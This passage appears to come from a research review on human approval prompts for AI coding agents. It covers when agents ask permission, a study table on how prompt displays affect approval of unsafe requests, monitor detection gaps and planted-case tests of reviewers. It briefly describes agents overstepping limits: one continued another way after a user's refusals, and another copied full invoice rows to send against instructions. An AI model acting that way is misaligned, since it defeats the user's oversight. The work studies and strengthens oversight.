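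A coding agent usually has more freedom to choose when to ask questions than a drone operator's assistant. It can set a doubtful step aside, continue work that doesn't depend on it, and ask several questions together when the user reaches a natural break. But the end of the task is often too late to ask. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

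### Fewer and larger questions

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, conclude that people can't approve every action of agents that carry out long tasks. They recommend that agents ask for approval at defined points, which depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. A Singapore government framework they cite lists four reasons to ask: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

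Reversibility is an especially useful test of whether a coding agent should ask permission, because developers can easily restore an earlier version of a file. The agent can edit these files without asking and save its questions for changes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Which questions the agent asks matters more than how many. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that asking less helped only when the system kept the important questions.

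A broader question can also make clearer what a user is refusing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected what he had meant by refusing. A prompt could let users choose between denying access to a password file and forbidding anything that needs the password.

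### Showing effects instead of commands

Even a well-chosen question fails if the user can't tell what she is approving. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should show. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The file name and the recipient both look fine, and only the earlier step reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, with one of four displays:

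| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display stated in plain words that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point drop in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. The results are exploratory because each display was tested with 20 people and the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis.

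Unsafe requests were also far more common than in ordinary coding. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved the same way, replacing the short description with the last display would, per hundred requests, take 28 more minutes, prevent 0.3 unsafe approvals, and cause 6 more refusals of legitimate requests. It therefore makes sense to show a full account of the effects for a few consequential requests, but not for every command.

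The display also depends on software working out the effects correctly. The statements in the experiment were always right, but in a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89% of the violations it observed. A reviewer who relied on it could miss the rest.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An organisation that relies on human approval can test whether reviewers catch dangerous commands as Anthropic did, by occasionally asking them to approve one that won't run even if they do. It should also record how often reviewers refuse harmless commands, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted one. Placing the tests at random points in a session would separate the effect of fatigue from differences between people. Reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would take about 100 planted commands early in sessions and another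 100 late in them, which is practical for a large team but not for one developer.

Researchers could use the same method to measure the curve that Turan assumes. They could also compare prompts about plans with prompts about commands on equal terms, by planting a known fault in each. For displays that describe effects, some of the planted cases should contain a wrong description. Hossain and colleagues call for a study of this kind, because a reviewer who just trusts the description would do well on every test where it is right.
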